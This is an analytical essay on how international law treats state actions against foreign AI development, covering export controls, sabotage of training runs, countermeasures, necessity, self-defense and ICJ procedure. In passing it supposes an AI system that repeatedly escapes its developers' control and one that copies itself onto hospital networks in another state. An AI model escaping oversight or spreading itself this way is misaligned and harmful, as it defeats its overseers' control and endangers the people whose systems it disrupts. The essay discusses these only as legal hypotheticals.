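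A trade treaty can make an export control unlawful, however. The main WTO agreement on goods forbids most export bans, and China complained about the American controls in December 2022. The United States relies on an exception for essential security interests and says other states may not second-guess its judgment. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, but it gave Russia considerable latitude and ruled in its favor. A state can invoke the exception even if the other country has done nothing wrong.

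Export controls are easier to defend when a country applies them to its own exports. The American rules also cover some chips that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, and other governments may object that the United States has no authority over those companies.

Sabotage, like an export control, might sometimes be lawful because it breaks no rule of international law. In their Lieber Institute article, Corn and Jensen say they cannot identify a rule that makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself, so its legality depends on what the operation does. They think the United States could quietly corrupt the data that Chinese developers use for training without using force, and perhaps without coercing China. If they are right, the United States would need no justification. But their article does not treat respect for sovereignty as a separate rule, and many governments would say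 that such an operation violates China's sovereignty.

### Countermeasures

A state that does breach an obligation needs a justification, and the most flexible one is a countermeasure. Articles 49 to 54 of the Articles on State Responsibility set the conditions:

- The other state must already have committed a wrongful act, and the state responding must be the one it injured.
- The aim must be to make the wrongdoer comply, not to punish it. As far as possible, the injured state must choose a measure that it can reverse.
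- A countermeasure may not involve the threat or use of force, or violate fundamental human rights.
- It must be in proportion to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake.
- The injured state must first call on the wrongdoer to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. It may take urgent measures to preserve its rights without that announcement and offer.
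- It must stop once the wrongdoer has complied, and normally also if the wrongful act has ended and the dispute is before a court that can make binding decisions.

For example, in 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from moving its passengers to a smaller plane in London on the way to Paris. The United States responded with an order against some Air France flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators found that France had breached the two countries' air services agreement and that the American response was not clearly disproportionate.

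A state that has been wronged can still commit a wrong itself by responding too harshly. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), Slovakia, as Czechoslovakia's successor in the dispute, argued that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube could be justified as a countermeasure. The ICJ agreed that Hungary had broken its treaty with Czechoslovakia by abandoning its share of a joint dam project. But the Court rejected Slovakia's argument because it considered the diversion disproportionate. Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

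A government with no legal grievance is in a worse position, because its countermeasures would themselves be unlawful. The International Law Commission warns that a state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment does so "at its own risk". Suppose a government sincerely believes that customary international law forbids superintelligence and suspends a treaty with the developer's home state. If a court later finds no such rule, the suspension was a breach, even though the government was sincere. This risk is serious for AI because so much of the law is in dispute.

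Secret sabotage also fits badly with countermeasures, because their purpose must be to make the other state comply with its obligations. Hendrycks and colleagues see the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage, because a rival could disrupt one without leaving obvious signs. But if the developer's home state puts the failure down to bad luck, it has no reason to change its policy. Britain said in 2018 that it does not accept a duty always to give notice before responding to a hostile cyber operation, but even a countermeasure taken without notice must have that purpose.

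The law is also unsettled on whether a state may take countermeasures on behalf of another. Article 54 leaves the question open by referring only to "lawful measures". In 2019 Estonia said that states could support an injured state with countermeasures against cyber operations, and France said they could not. If a home state's negligence injured only a small country, that country might therefore have to take countermeasures alone.

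### Necessity

Necessity is the ground that best fits the fear of losing control of a system, because it doesn't require anyone to have committed a wrong. Under Article 25, a state may breach an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state owed the obligation, or of the international community. A state may not plead necessity if it contributed to the situation.

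One of the International Law Commission's examples is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, in March 1967. After other attempts to contain the oil failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn what was left. No state protested. A government that wanted to disable a foreign data center might cite the case, because Britain destroyed foreign private property to prevent a disaster. But the ship was already leaking oil, and it was not on another country's territory.

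Hungary made the same plea of necessity in the Danube case, arguing that the dams threatened its environment and Budapest's drinking water. The ICJ rejected the plea because it found the dangers too uncertain and thought Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways. But the Court also said that a peril may count as imminent, however far off it is, if it is certain and inevitable.

Hardly anyone could show that a catastrophe from a particular training run was certain and inevitable. The Commission's standard is slightly less strict, because it accepts some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Leaked test results showing that a system had repeatedly escaped its developers' control would be much better evidence than a survey of researchers.

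The "only way" condition may be even harder to meet. A government cannot plead necessity if a lawful alternative exists, even an expensive one, so it would have to explain why export controls, negotiation or an appeal to the Security Council would not work. It would also have to show that sabotage would work. If MIRI is right that sabotage mostly causes delay, the government would need to explain how a few months' delay protects it.

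The United States and China would have a further problem because each has encouraged its own developers to move fast. If either claimed that the other's program was a grave peril, a court could well decide that the claimant had contributed to the danger by joining the race. A country without frontier developers, such as Barbados, would have a better plea but probably no means of carrying out the sabotage.

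Necessity also can't excuse aggression, because the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm. At most, necessity might excuse a limited cyber operation, and Article 27 leaves open whether the state that carried it out would have to pay for the damage.

### Self-defense and the Osirak reactor

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments and lawyers accept that a state may also defend itself against an attack that is about to happen. They usually cite the *Caroline* incident of December 1837, in which British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed a steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of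 means, and no moment for deliberation".

Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981 is the closest precedent for attacking a technology project before it is finished. Israel said that Iraq meant to make nuclear weapons there, and that the attack had to come before the reactor started up because bombing it later would spread radioactive fallout. A government could make a similar argument for attacking before a training run ends, since destroying a data center is of little use once copies of the model exist elsewhere.

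The Security Council unanimously rejected Israel's claim of self-defense. In Resolution 487 it strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. It also recognized the right of Iraq and all other states to establish programs of "technological and nuclear development" for peaceful purposes. The United States voted for the resolution. Britain's representative echoed Webster, saying there had been no instant or overwhelming need for self-defense.

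A home state would quote that resolution, whose reference to technological development could include AI. But the Council relied on the facts that Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that international inspectors had access to its nuclear sites. A home state that let nobody inspect its developers would have a weaker case for sympathy, though refusing inspection would not make a training run an armed attack.

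State practice has been less consistent since then. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States called its strikes collective self-defense. China and Russia condemned them, but many Western governments did not, and the Council adopted no resolution like the one on Osirak. Britain and the United States also interpret "imminent" more broadly than Webster did, and consider whether a state would get another chance to stop the attack.

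Even the looser reading requires that somebody be preparing an attack, which is why Corn and Jensen rule out self-defense against China's development of AI. A country would have a much better claim if a rival had ordered its laboratory to build a system for disabling that country's nuclear forces and was about to use it. Loss of control fits Article 51 poorly, because an accident at a laboratory is not an armed attack by its home state, however many people it might kill.

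The state that strikes also bears the burden of proof. The United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, saying that Iran had attacked ships. In its 2003 judgment in *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ found that the United States had not proved that Iran had carried out an armed attack that justified the strikes. It called the requirement that self-defense be necessary "strict and objective", so a government's sincere fear is not enough to justify force.

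### The Security Council

The Security Council can act without finding that any state has done wrong. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it need only determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although no state was to blame for the virus.

The UN Security Council can order a state to stop something that the state claims a right to do. Iran maintained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed it to enrich uranium. In 2006 the Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and it imposed sanctions when Iran did not. In principle the Council could require an AI developer's home state to suspend a training run and accept inspections, and could authorize force if lesser measures failed.

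In practice the Council will not do this to the leading AI states. A decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member. The United States, China, Britain and France are permanent members, so each could protect its own developers. The Council is more likely to be useful against a smaller country that hosted a dangerous project, if none of the five permanent members wanted to shield it.

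### State B disables a training cluster

A private company in state A is training a model meant to automate AI research. State A has no rules for such runs. Its rival, state B, fears what the model could do. B's military ends the run with malware that shuts off the cooling and ruins thousands of chips. Nobody is hurt. Assume for now that A has breached no obligation and that the Security Council has done nothing.

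B's military is a state organ, so the sabotage is B's act, and it almost certainly breaches an obligation. Even governments that think harmless spying does not violate sovereignty mostly accept that destroying equipment does. Physical damage on this scale may also amount to a use of force. If B wanted to make A abandon its AI policy, the sabotage could also be prohibited intervention. B cannot defend itself by pointing out that the company is private, because the data center is on A's territory.

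| Possible ground | What B would have to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful act | The sabotage breached no obligation to A | Fails, though B could refuse to sell new chips |
| Countermeasure | A had already committed a wrong that injured B | Fails |
| Necessity | The sabotage was the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril | Very probably fails |
| Self-defense | An armed attack by A had happened or, on some views, was imminent | Fails |
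| Security Council | The Council had authorized the sabotage | Fails |

B has therefore committed an internationally wrongful act and owes A reparation. A may take countermeasures against B. If B had destroyed the building with a missile, that could well have been an armed attack, which would give A the right of self-defense.

Suppose instead that A had a duty to assess the run for dangers abroad and ignored B's documented requests to do so. B, as one of the states at risk, could then take countermeasures. It still couldn't ruin the chips, because that damage would be irreversible and may amount to a use of force. But after warning A, it might suspend a trade concession or briefly and reversibly cut off the company's access to the cluster to press A for an assessment.

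Necessity would become more plausible if the company's system had already copied itself onto hospital networks in B and was disrupting them, and A refused to intervene. A limited operation to shut down the machines that controlled it might then be the only way to stop the damage. This would be closer to burning the oil in the *Torrey Canyon*, and B would not have to prove that A was at fault.

### Who could bring a claim against A?

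If A had breached an obligation, Articles 42 and 48 would determine which states could complain. Under Article 42, a state counts as injured if A owed the obligation to it individually. A state may also count as injured if A owed the obligation to a group of states or to the international community as a whole, and the breach specially affected that state. For example, Nicaragua could complain about the Costa Rican road because the river at risk belonged to Nicaragua.

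Article 42 also treats every party as injured if the breach radically changes the position of all the others. The International Law Commission gives disarmament treaties as an example, because each party disarms on the understanding that the rest will too. A treaty against superintelligence would probably be another.

Under Article 48, other states may complain about a breach of an obligation that protects a collective interest or is owed to the international community as a whole. They can demand that the breach stop, and claim reparation for the victims but not for themselves. Belgium won a case against Senegal in 2012 on a similar basis. It complained that Senegal had not prosecuted Chad's former president, Hissène Habré, for torture, and the ICJ held that any party to the Convention against Torture could bring such a claim.

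In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ said that states owe the international community as a whole a duty to protect the climate from significant harm. A claimant could argue that states owe the same kind of duty regarding AI systems that might endanger everyone, so any state could complain about such a system. The claimant would first have to show that the duty covers AI.

Even if a state has a right to complain, the ICJ can decide the dispute only if both states have consented, whether by a general declaration, in a treaty or for the particular case. The United States withdrew its general declaration in 1985, after the Court accepted Nicaragua's case over the contras. The People's Republic of China has never made one. Some treaties give the Court jurisdiction over disputes about their own terms, but both countries have often opted out of such clauses, and none of those treaties is about AI.

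Britain, another country with frontier developers, accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. But it excludes disputes with current and former members of the Commonwealth, so Barbados could not sue it on that basis. France withdrew its acceptance in 1974, during the nuclear tests cases.

Winning a case at the ICJ would not guarantee compliance. The winning state can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but any permanent member can veto that. Nicaragua asked in 1986, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

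### Asking for an advisory opinion

An advisory opinion is the more likely route to the ICJ because it does not require the consent of the United States or China. Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly may ask the Court about any legal question. The Court can decline, but it has never refused a request from the Assembly. In 1994 the Assembly voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask about nuclear weapons, despite opposition from most of the nuclear powers.

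The UN's specialized agencies may ask the International Court of Justice for advisory opinions only on matters within their own work. The World Health Organization asked whether using nuclear weapons was legal, and in 1996 the Court refused to answer because the question was outside the organization's remit. The Court would probably also refuse if the International Telecommunication Union asked whether states may build superintelligence.

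The wording of a request for an advisory opinion would matter a great deal. If the Assembly asked whether international law prohibits the development of superintelligence, the Court might look for a specific ban, find none and stop there, as it did with Kosovo's declaration of independence. The request on climate change was more useful because it concerned states' obligations and the consequences of breaching them. A similar request about AI could cover risk assessment, control of private developers and cooperation with states at risk.

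Even a non-binding opinion could make countermeasures less risky by clarifying what a home state must do. It could also set back the governments that asked for it, because a home state would cite any finding that it had no such duty whenever another state complained.
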